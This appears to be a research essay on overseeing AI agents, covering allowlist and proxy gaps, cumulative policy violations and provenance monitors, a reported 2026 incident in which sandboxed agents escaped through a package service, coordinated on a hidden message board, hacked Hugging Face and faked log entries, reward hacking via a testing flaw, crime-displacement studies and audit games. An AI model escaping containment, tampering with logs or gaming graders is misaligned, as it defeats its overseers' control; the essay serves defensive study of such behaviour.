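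An allowlist entry grants even more access if the host fetches web addresses on request, as some services do, because the agent can then use it to reach sites that aren't on the list. Anthropic's repair, a new proxy, rejects other customers' keys and also blocks the headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent.

An agent's permissions can also expand after someone has approved them. A program on the user's computer changes only when somebody updates it, but the owner of a remote service can add a function at any time, and the existing permission then covers it. For this reason, Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory. It advises companies to treat any others as untrusted and to test them on fake data first.

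The right remedy is a tighter boundary. Whoever writes the entry has to identify the functions the task needs, and the proxy has to check the operation and the account as well as the host. Reviewing the finished work would have missed the Cowork leak, since the document the user asked for could have been flawless. Sampling the logs would have helped little because, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised call after such a leak. A reviewer would need a log of whose key each request carried, and a proxy that can record the key can also block the request.

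### Harmless steps that add up

Checking each request more closely doesn't help when the harm comes from a combination of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the raw invoice rows. The agent then requests approval to send this file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

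Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, can be seen in a single action, such as a payment to a forbidden account.

A reviewer who sees only the current action can't catch harm that accumulates across actions. If an agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, the reviewer sees the same prompt whether the session is honest or harmful. The reviewer will therefore refuse the same share of honest and harmful requests, so their recall equals their false-positive rate and a refusal is no evidence of harm. A more careful person or a stronger model would do no better with the same prompt.

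Showing the reviewer the history helps. Hossain and colleagues split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly among four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests. Six were harmful, and four of those six were cumulative violations.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
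| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface shows a short statement of the consequence above the decision buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting log events. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last interface reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

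The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests when the interface showed them more information. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, reviewers with these rates would wrongly refuse about 18 legitimate requests for each harmful one they caught, with either the first interface or the last. They would still catch more of the harmful requests with the last interface (76%) than with the first (45%). But half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were harmful. If people reviewing agents miss more harmful requests when these are rare, as people do with rare targets in visual search, both percentages are too high for ordinary work.

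Software can follow the history too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every tool call and keeps track of which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

$$\text{ancestry}(\text{new file}) \supseteq \text{ancestry}(\text{input}_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{ancestry}(\text{input}_k)$$

Before a consequential action, the monitor checks this ancestry against the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In a test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of those 80.

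When the monitor blocked every violation and every unknown, the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden, out of 120 with attacks, fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. In 120 runs without attacks, blocking reduced the number of completed tasks by 4 per model. Both models were small and the test drew on only 24 attack templates, so these figures are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker. A modified attack strategy cut the number of cumulative violations detected from 69 to 60.

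The monitor works much like the information-flow systems described earlier, but "summary totals only" is harder to enforce than a list of permitted readers. If labels passed from the rows to anything computed from them, the totals would be as restricted as the rows, and the system would block the legitimate report too. Someone has to specify that the result of adding up the rows may be sent.

For a recurring task, it is simpler to tighten the boundary by giving the agent a tool that returns only totals, so that it never holds the raw rows. Reviewing the finished work also catches the problem here if the reviewer opens `report.csv`, where the rows are visible, though it would be harder if the agent had worked the same figures into a paragraph. A sample of single actions would miss the problem just as a single prompt does, so a company that samples has to read whole sessions. OpenAI came to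 a similar view after a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that its tests hadn't covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model and added monitoring of entire runs.

### Harm that leaves later

An agent that stays within its sandbox can still do harm if people use its flawed work outside it. Suppose the agent writes a login check that accepts expired passwords. It edits only permitted files, the tests pass, and no data leaves the sandbox. The damage starts weeks later, when the team deploys the code and strangers log in.

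Auto-review, Codex's reviewing model, judges only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make such a request look innocent, or "may act within the sandbox in ways Auto-review never sees". They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

Tighter restrictions wouldn't stop an agent from writing a faulty login check, because writing code in the project is its job. It makes sense to review the finished work before anyone deploys it, because the code can't hurt customers until then and one set of changes takes less time to read than a hundred separate edits. The reviewer still has to be able to recognise the flaw.

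Some results look right even to a competent reviewer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to access the original package, and copied that into its submission, which earned a high reward. Only the session record showed how the agent had produced the submission, so this kind of harm calls for sampling permitted actions for review. OpenAI is now expanding its use of automated graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded.

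Other files never reach a checkpoint. Many agents keep notes and instructions from one session to the next, and Anthropic warns that an instruction injected into any of these files reloads every time the agent starts. The web page it came from may be gone by then. Because memory files are never deployed, people have no obvious occasion to read them. A tighter boundary does help here, because an agent that starts each session with an empty workspace has no old files to reload. For agents that need a lasting memory, Anthropic expects that classifier checks at the start of each session will have to become more common.

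### A boundary that gives way

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, but OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could reach the internet to download packages.

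Agents had begun to misuse this service two months earlier, during training. OpenAI gives the following timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet through the service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI observes an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
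| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashes the service, and the security team opens an incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face |

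Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 session transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The package service wasn't designed to hide its users' activity from each other, so an agent with permission to install software could leave notes for the others. Like the entry on Cowork's allowlist, access to the service allowed more than anyone had intended. The agents needed more than this access to reach the internet and get into other systems, and they also used flaws that nobody had known about.

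Impossible tasks caused much of this. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret strings without exploiting anything, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents obtained the strings, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

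The agents' own reluctance was an unreliable safeguard. Some read the board and declined to take part. One paused because it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Reviewing the finished work would not have revealed the break-in, which happened while the agents were working and left no trace in a correct answer. Monitoring inside the boundary had a much better chance of catching it. About 1,200 agents were on the board, so even a modest random sample of sessions would probably have included one of them, but somebody would have had to read that session within three days to prevent the break-in.

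OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors on the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the sightings in late May hadn't prompted the leaders of the July response to look for a message board. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

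OpenAI has also tightened the boundary several times, with mixed results. In September it paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent that had used DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to reach a remote chatbot (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presented an offline training environment. It reported that the company's strongest models, when set to attack this environment, still found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

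OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore sets out several layers of safeguards. Models in development stay in sandboxes with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI tests its alignment and closely monitors its behavior when staff use it. This design assumes that any one layer may fail, which seems wise given the October test results.

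Boundaries now face much stronger attackers than they did even in the summer. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, yet it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation.

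The models found a way into a network whose design had passed a security review, so a company can't conclude much from its own experts reviewing a boundary and finding no holes. The result doesn't mean that these models can escape from any sandbox, because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A company network also exposes many more services to an attacker than a well-built sandbox does.

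### Activity out of sight

Isolation can also prevent a company from noticing problems. Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from security software, which Anthropic found to be a problem for companies that compliance rules require to monitor all their computers. An attack may be over by the time administrators export the logs.

A log is also less reliable if the agent can influence what goes into it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and METR found such false entries, all small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt adds that agents altered some action logs they could reach, but the investigators' transcripts came from a different source, in which they found no successful edits.

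Tightening the restrictions makes this problem worse unless reviewers also get a way to see what the agent does within them. Reviewers can check the finished work without seeing the agent's actions, but they will miss harm that leaves no trace in the result. Sampling actions for review requires a record of them, so the program that keeps the record has to run where the agent can't alter it. Even without tampering, gaps in the record make monitoring less effective. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only part of the record, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Blocking every unknown case then reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 83% to 77%.

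The records themselves can be dangerous for a model to read. After the internal exercise in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in a Slack channel. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A model that samples agents' sessions also reads any instructions attackers have planted in them, so it should have no tools to carry them out.

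## Do attackers move to whatever is left open?

Closing a gap in a boundary helps little if the attacker can cause the same harm by another route. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service its agents had been misusing, the agents regained internet access within days. Criminologists have studied this problem for much longer, because critics of locks, cameras and police patrols often object that these measures only move crime elsewhere.

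Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, calls such a move displacement and distinguishes five forms, according to what the offender changes. (The agent examples below are invented.)

| What changes | In ordinary crime | In attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Place | drug dealers move to another corner | the attacker sends stolen data through another permitted host |
| Time | robbers wait until a patrol has ended | the attacker strikes at night, when nobody reads the alerts |
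| Target | burglars switch from homes to shops | the attacker turns to another company's agents |
| Method | burglars come in at the front because a gate blocks the back | the attacker hides instructions in a code library instead of an email |
| Offence | burglars steal cars instead | the attacker, unable to steal files, deletes them |

The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among places, times or targets that the measure doesn't protect. For example, a project against burglary in shops may reduce shoplifting too.

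### The record from crime prevention

Guerette and Bowers published the best-known review in 2009. It covers situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found 102 evaluations that allowed a check for side effects, with 574 separate examinations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the examinations and diffusion in 27%. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of them:

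| Form | Examinations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The near tie between the two effects comes from the first row. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of examinations and diffusion in only 17%. Those rows are more relevant to agents, because someone attacking over a network can easily change target or method and is little affected by physical distance, but they rest on much less evidence.

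All these percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations had weak designs, and most gave no way to compare the amount of displacement or diffusion with the gain. The 26% is the share of examinations in which some crime seemed to move, not the share of crime that moved.

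A typical study of displacement in space compares crime before and after the measure in the protected area, the ring around it, and a similar area elsewhere. The similar area indicates what would have happened without the measure. If crime in the ring rises relative to that area, some of it has probably moved there from the protected area. If it falls, the protection has probably spread to the ring.

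Later reviews of policing pooled the size of these changes, and they mostly agree with Guerette and Bowers. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, combined 16 evaluations and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 78 tests of extra policing in small, high-crime areas, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Researchers looked for side effects in 46 of the tests and found that, overall, the benefits tended to spread to the surrounding streets. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reports a similar spread across 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder. Displacement was also uncommon in the 43 studies of larger areas covered by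 *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*.

CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from a British centre for security research, gives much higher figures for both effects. It found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). Much of the difference probably comes from what each review counted. CREST counted a study if any form of displacement turned up, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each examination separately and had more than five per evaluation. The 91% may also be inflated, since researchers who notice crime falling nearby have a reason to measure and report it.

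The more serious problem for anyone interested in computers is that these studies can't detect some shifts in crime. Guerette concedes that offenders may move to another police force's area, or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. If a burglar took up card fraud, the burglary scheme would look successful in its evaluation.

### Why partial displacement still leaves a gain

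Guerette gives the example of a project that prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur in another, for a net reduction of 50. When police in Philadelphia put foot patrols in 60 violent areas, violent street crime in those areas fell by 23%. Some of it moved nearby, but Braga and colleagues report that the reduction was larger than the displacement. Guerette and Bowers also found that reductions were larger than displacement on average in the 13 evaluations that had enough data.

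The crimes may not be equally harmful, however. Suppose a measure prevents $N$ crimes that each do harm $h$, and $M$ new crimes occur elsewhere that each do harm $k$. Then

$$\text{net gain} = Nh - Mk, \qquad \text{which is positive if } \frac{M}{N} < \frac{h}{k}$$

If the old and new crimes are equally harmful, a measure reduces total harm unless every crime moves. If the new crimes are twice as harmful, the benefit disappears once half of the crimes have moved. A measure can therefore increase total harm even though the number of crimes falls, and it can reduce harm even when every crime moves, as when robbers turn to petty theft.

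CREST describes how, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking because they could bypass the checks or supply access cards. This change may have been for the worse, since the port then faced a threat from people it had to trust. Guerette would not call it displacement, a term he reserves for changes existing offenders make.

### Chip cards

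Payment cards are a case with good financial data. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, so it protects against counterfeit cards in shops, but it doesn't protect payments made by typing the card number into a website.

The United States adopted chips late and quickly. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve report, found that chips authenticated 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 and 26.4% in 2016. Counterfeit-card fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion in that year, while remote fraud grew:

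| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| per $10,000 of in-person payments | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| per $10,000 of remote payments | $15.45 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion |
| per $10,000 of all card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Some of the rise in remote fraud reflects the growth of online trade. Dividing the amount of fraud by the fraud rate shows that remote payments grew from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 rate, fraud on the larger total would have been about $3.77 billion. Growth in trade therefore accounts for about $0.37 billion of the increase, and the higher fraud rate accounts for the other $0.80 billion.

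By the same calculation, the lower rate for in-person payments avoided about $0.88 billion of fraud. If chips caused the whole rise in the remote rate, displacement cancelled about nine-tenths of that reduction within a year.

But chips probably did not cause all of it. The remote fraud rate on debit cards had already risen by about $2 per $10,000 a year, from $9.87 in 2012 to $16.31 in 2015, when hardly any payments used chips. The rate for all cards rose by $3.26 in 2016. These figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the increase could have happened without chips. Gerdes and colleagues also warn against inferring much from two years of data.

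A longer record makes sudden displacement look even less likely, at least for ordinary debit cards. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that their remote fraud rate rose gradually over the decade, with no surge immediately after the change to chips. However, remote fraud rose sharply in Britain, France and Australia after they adopted chips, according to work by Doug King of the Atlanta Federal Reserve, summarised in the trade publication Digital Transactions.

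Chips didn't stop all fraud in shops either. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found no fall in the counterfeit fraud rate for debit payments on dual-message networks, which usually don't ask for a PIN. On those payments, losses from in-person fraud fell for the banks that issue cards but rose for merchants and cardholders. So a measure can shift losses from one victim to another, and whoever introduced it may see only the improvement. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, reports that between 2021 and 2023 the in-person fraud rate fell on dual-message networks and rose on the others, while the remote fraud rate kept rising on both types of network.

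Remote fraud increased abroad, but Britain, France and Australia later brought their rates down, according to *Remote Card Payment Fraud* (Hayashi, 2020). To do so, they had to defend remote payments as well as in-person ones. In each country, a central bank, a trade association or a self-regulatory body coordinated the work.

### Macros in Office files

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and attackers had long used them to install malware when people opened email attachments.

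The security company Proofpoint examined attachments in malicious email campaigns from October 2021 to June 2022. Vumetric's *As Microsoft blocks Office macros, hackers find new attack vectors* (2022) reports that the use of macros fell by 66%. The number of campaigns with container files, which pack other files inside them, rose from about 70 in October to nearly 200 in June, according to Computer Weekly.

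The new files exploited a gap in Microsoft's rule. Windows marks downloaded files, and Office blocks macros in marked files. A downloaded container got the mark, but the document inside it did not, so Office treated the extracted document as a local file. The victim still had to enable its macros, but attackers could avoid that step by including a shortcut in the container to start a program directly. FLOWSH, the shell that tracks where an agent's data came from, is designed to prevent this kind of gap by passing a file's labels on to whatever a command makes from it.

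Much of the change came before the block reached most users. The Stack's *One of the largest email threat landscape shifts in recent history* (2022) reports that the block started on April 12 in a preview version of Office and on July 27 in the main version, by which time Proofpoint's data had ended. The attackers were apparently responding to the announcement, but the count starts four months before it, so some of the shift may have had other causes.

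These figures are weaker evidence than the Federal Reserve's. They come from a company that sells email security, and they count campaigns instead of victims, so they don't show whether fewer people lost anything. Proofpoint also found that attackers still used documents with macros. The data show that attackers can replace a blocked method within months, but not whether the block failed.

### What makes an attacker move

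How hard it is to switch explains much of the difference between street crime and computer crime. Guerette doubts that a casual shoplifter would travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. By contrast, *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) points out that a spammer whose server is blacklisted can just change its address or domain name.

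The attackers who gave up macros were more like the spammer than the shoplifter, because although they had to repackage their malware, they could presumably still send it to the same people in the same way.

Attackers are also more likely to move if they know exactly what the defence covers. Protection seems to spread partly because offenders overestimate how much it covers. After vehicle tracking systems were introduced in six large American cities, thefts fell citywide, not only among owners who had bought one. A thief can't easily tell which cars have a hidden tracker. Conversely, CREST found that crime moved to other times mainly where offenders regarded patrols as temporary.

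Police have tried to create such uncertainty online. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines a campaign against booters, websites that charge to flood a victim's server with traffic. Police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023, and also set up deceptive sites. A customer who loses one service then has to worry that the next belongs to the police. Microsoft had to do nearly the opposite, because businesses that relied on macros needed to know what it would block and when.

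Finally, whether attackers move depends on what they can gain from the next route. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, related crimes fell, and there was no evidence that criminals switched to robbing banks, which is presumably harder and riskier. New identity checks in Sweden cut cheque fraud without an apparent increase in other crimes. Online shopping offered card thieves a much closer substitute, because they could profit from stolen card numbers there too.

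Guerette warns that such explanations of where crime goes are mostly untested. They fit the cases well, but a move is easy to explain after it has happened.

### Attackers with AI models

Guerette gives several reasons why offenders often don't move: they know only a few ways to commit crimes, they need time to learn others, and some have little time for crime. These limits hardly apply to an attacker who uses an AI model, because the model can already carry out many methods and try them in parallel, at little cost per attempt. Repeated attempts made prompt injection far more successful on Gray Swan's benchmark. That result concerns persistence against one model, not moving to a new route, but both require many cheap attempts.

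Protection is also less likely to spread from restricted agents to others. Unlike a burglar, who can't rehearse in the victim's house, an attacker can install the same agent product, read its documentation and test attacks on it without alerting anyone. They may know the standard boundary better than a company's staff before they approach that company. Local details, such as which credentials are decoys that set off an alarm, are harder to learn in advance.

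The figure of 26% therefore seems too low for automated attackers, though nobody can derive a better one from burglary. A company can control whether a close substitute exists. If it bans `rm`, an attacker can still delete files with Python, but making the files read-only blocks every method of deletion. Keeping a credential outside the sandbox likewise blocks every method of stealing it from the sandbox. The attacker then has to choose another target or kind of harm, which may be harder or less rewarding.

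A restriction on what actions can reach is therefore much less vulnerable to displacement than a rule about what they look like. Chip cards fall in between, because the chip made the card hard to copy but left the card number worth stealing.

Even when a technical boundary is good, attackers can still go through people. Traffickers in Rotterdam used port employees, and the researcher in Anthropic's internal exercise got a colleague to paste the malicious prompt. If planting instructions in web pages becomes harder, attackers will probably try harder to deceive users, whose requests many systems treat as trusted. Users can also remove the boundary if they find it too annoying.

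### Agents that only want to finish

An agent that misreads an instruction isn't trying to cause harm, so it won't look for another way to cause it when a restriction blocks the harmful action. But it is still trying to finish its task, so it may try a different step instead. Whether that step is safer or riskier depends on what other actions are available to the agent.

Restricted agents sometimes switch to an action that passes review and sometimes to one that isn't reviewed. After a denial, Codex often found an alternative that its reviewing model accepted. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that lacked a clean-up command switched from a reviewed action to file edits that auto mode's classifier didn't check.

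The designer of a restriction can influence this choice by providing a good alternative. Guerette similarly advises police to provide alternatives, such as moving a popular teenage cruising strip to a designated area away from homes and shops. The Kubernetes system described earlier gives agents an alternative by responding to a forbidden deletion with an instruction to open a change request. If the system only refused, the agent would be left to find its own substitute, perhaps one the designer hadn't considered.

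An agent with its own aims would behave more like the automated attacker. It would also start inside the boundary, where it could learn from every refusal.

### What tests of agents leave out

Most of the experiments on agent boundaries can't measure displacement. The tests of FLOWSH, SPIDES and the seL4 kernel used set lists of attacks, each with a fixed goal. If a boundary stopped an attack, the researchers recorded a success, and no attacker then tried a different goal or a different company. Alhindi's worst-case script came closer, since it made every call the attacker wanted, but it too pursued one given goal at a time. Hossain and colleagues tried a modified attack strategy, which got more violations past their monitor, but changing methods against a single defence doesn't show how much harm the attacker would do elsewhere.

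Researchers could test this directly by giving automated attackers a fixed amount of computing power and a free choice among several routes and goals. They would close one route for a randomly chosen half of the attackers, then compare the total harm in the two groups, including harm to agents that the restriction doesn't cover. They would need to weight the harms, since ten small leaks may matter less than one deleted database. Repeating the test with attackers who know about the restriction in advance and with attackers who must discover it would show how much secrecy helps.

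Companies could also learn from attacks that fail. *Assessing the Aftermath* used traffic to the notices that police had put on seized booter sites to study how customers moved between services. An agent's network proxy can similarly record each refused request and the agent's next few actions. This record would capture attempts to find another route within the company, but not an attacker who moves on to another company.

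## How should the remaining reviews be allocated?

A company whose reviewers have time for 20 of the day's 700 risky actions has to choose which 20 they read. Attackers switch to kinds of action that nobody reviews, which are as useful to them as gaps in the boundary. The company therefore can't put all its reviews where past mistakes did the most harm, as it could if mistakes were the only concern.

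Game theorists call this kind of problem an audit game. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, take the example of a hospital that audits its employees' access to patients' records. The hospital can't check every access, so it commits to a probability of auditing each target. The employee learns these probabilities and picks the best target. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the hospital audits target $i$. If a violation is worth $g_i$ to the employee when nobody audits it and $c_i$ when somebody does, and the hospital adds a penalty $x$ for those it catches, the employee can expect

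$$p_i\,(c_i - x) + (1 - p_i)\,g_i$$

The hospital sets the probabilities and the penalty to get the best result for itself, given that the employee will respond this way. It can't just set the highest possible penalty, because a fearful workplace also harms the hospital.

Blocki and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the probabilities and that only the outcome of each random draw stays secret. A defence shouldn't depend on hiding how it works, which is also why cryptographers publish their methods.

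The audit rate needed to deter a violation depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose an employee gains 10 from snooping if not caught and loses 40 if caught. Snooping stops being worthwhile once the chance of an audit exceeds 20%. With no penalty, it is worthwhile unless an audit is certain. An employee can lose their job, but an anonymous attacker who hides instructions in a web page loses little more than one attempt. Reviewers of agents therefore can't rely much on deterring outsiders, and mostly have to catch the harmful action itself.

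The original model has a single auditor who can check anything. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several auditors, each able to check only some targets. For example, a company might have five kinds of database change and only two engineers who can judge them, each able to check one kind at a time. The five review probabilities can then add up to at most 2, however many other reviewers the company employs. The paper also suggests grouping similar targets, such as celebrities' medical records, and setting one policy for each group. A company could do the same with kinds of agent action.

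### Three routes and one review

Suppose an attacker wants to get private data out of a company through its coding agents. Route A is the open web, and a leak there is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the company the same amount. Route B is a shared repository, where a leak is worth 2. In each session the company can review one route. The review always catches an attack on that route, and a caught attack is worth nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

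If the company always reviews A, the attacker uses B and gets 2. If it picks a route by tossing a coin, the attacker uses A and gets 5 on average. Now let the company review A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. An attack through A succeeds when the review goes to B, and the reverse, so the attacker expects $10(1-p)$ from A and $2p$ from B. The company does best when the two are equal:

$$10(1-p) = 2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{6}, \qquad \text{attacker's gain} = \tfrac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

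Reviewing the less valuable route one time in six thus leaves the attacker with less than always guarding the more valuable one.

The same method works for more routes. If route $i$ is worth $v_i$ and the company wants to leave the attacker no more than $u$, it has to review that route with probability

$$p_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{u}{v_i}\right)$$

It then lowers $u$ until the probabilities use up its reviews. A route worth less than $u$ needs no review, because the attacker already has a better option.

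*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar pattern for people who may lie to get a benefit, such as a US welfare payment for applicants who report less than $2,000 in assets. Its near-optimal policies audit a claim with probability $(\text{payment} - u)/\text{penalty}$, so that the false claims worth auditing are almost equally attractive to make. If the only penalty is losing the payment, this is the formula above. The paper also shows that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off.

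Now the company blocks the open web but allowlists a package registry, because its agents still need to install libraries. Until now, requests to the registry were reviewed along with other web requests. The company believes they are harmless on their own and lets them run without review. In fact, an attacker can leak data through the registry, and this route, C, is worth 3.

If the company spends every review on B, the attacker uses C and gets 3, which is worse for the company than the 1.67 before the restriction. If it reviews B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, the attacker gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from B and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from C. Blocking A was a good idea, and the loss in the first case came from no longer reviewing C. If C had always been open and unreviewed, the attacker would already have been getting 3, and blocking A would have made no difference.

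### Checking the actions believed harmless

The company doesn't know whether C is dangerous, and every review of C is one fewer for B. Suppose it thinks the probability that C is dangerous is $q$. If it reviews only B, it loses $3q$ on average. If it splits its reviews 0.4 and 0.6, it loses 1.2 whether or not C is dangerous, because the attacker can always use B instead. For a single session, the split is therefore better only if $q$ is above 0.4. A company that is 90% sure C is safe would lose 0.3 on average by reviewing only B and 1.2 by splitting its reviews.

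That calculation leaves out what the company learns. If a reviewer finds a leak through C, the company can close the route for every later session, whereas a leak that nobody looks for can continue indefinitely. It therefore makes sense to keep sampling actions believed harmless until there is good evidence that they are, even when those reviews prevent little immediate harm.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a random sample of $n$ actions contains no harmful ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all such actions are harmful. After 300 clean reviews, that limit is 1%, which would still allow up to about 93 harmful actions a day in the earlier example with 9,300 actions inside the boundary. Attackers may also not have found the route yet, in which case even a perfect record is no evidence of how much harm they could do through that route.

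Attacking the route on purpose is more informative. An engineer can try to upload a file to the registry from inside the sandbox, using someone else's key. If the proxy refuses every kind of upload, the company has reason to trust the route regardless of who has tried it so far. It can then cut sampling to a low level and raise it again whenever someone changes the proxy or the allowlist.

Random sampling is also much better at catching harms that involve many actions than harms that involve only one. Suppose the company sets aside 5 of its 20 daily reviews for the 9,300 actions inside the boundary. A single harmful upload has about a 1 in 1,860 chance of being reviewed. But if 1,000 of the 9,300 actions belong to some forbidden activity, as with the message board in the Hugging Face incident, the chance of reviewing at least one is 43% on the first day and 94% within five days. For single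 uploads, the company needs a tighter boundary or a cheap model that checks every action.

### Alerts at a hospital

The most detailed applied study, *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018), uses data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff access electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day. These accesses set off more than 30,000 alerts, far too many for the privacy officers to investigate. The researchers searched the logs of 28 working days in 2017 for signs that an employee might know the patient personally. The two might share a last name, a home address or a department, or live within half a mile of each other. Combinations of these signs gave seven types of alert, which together produced about 420 alerts a day.

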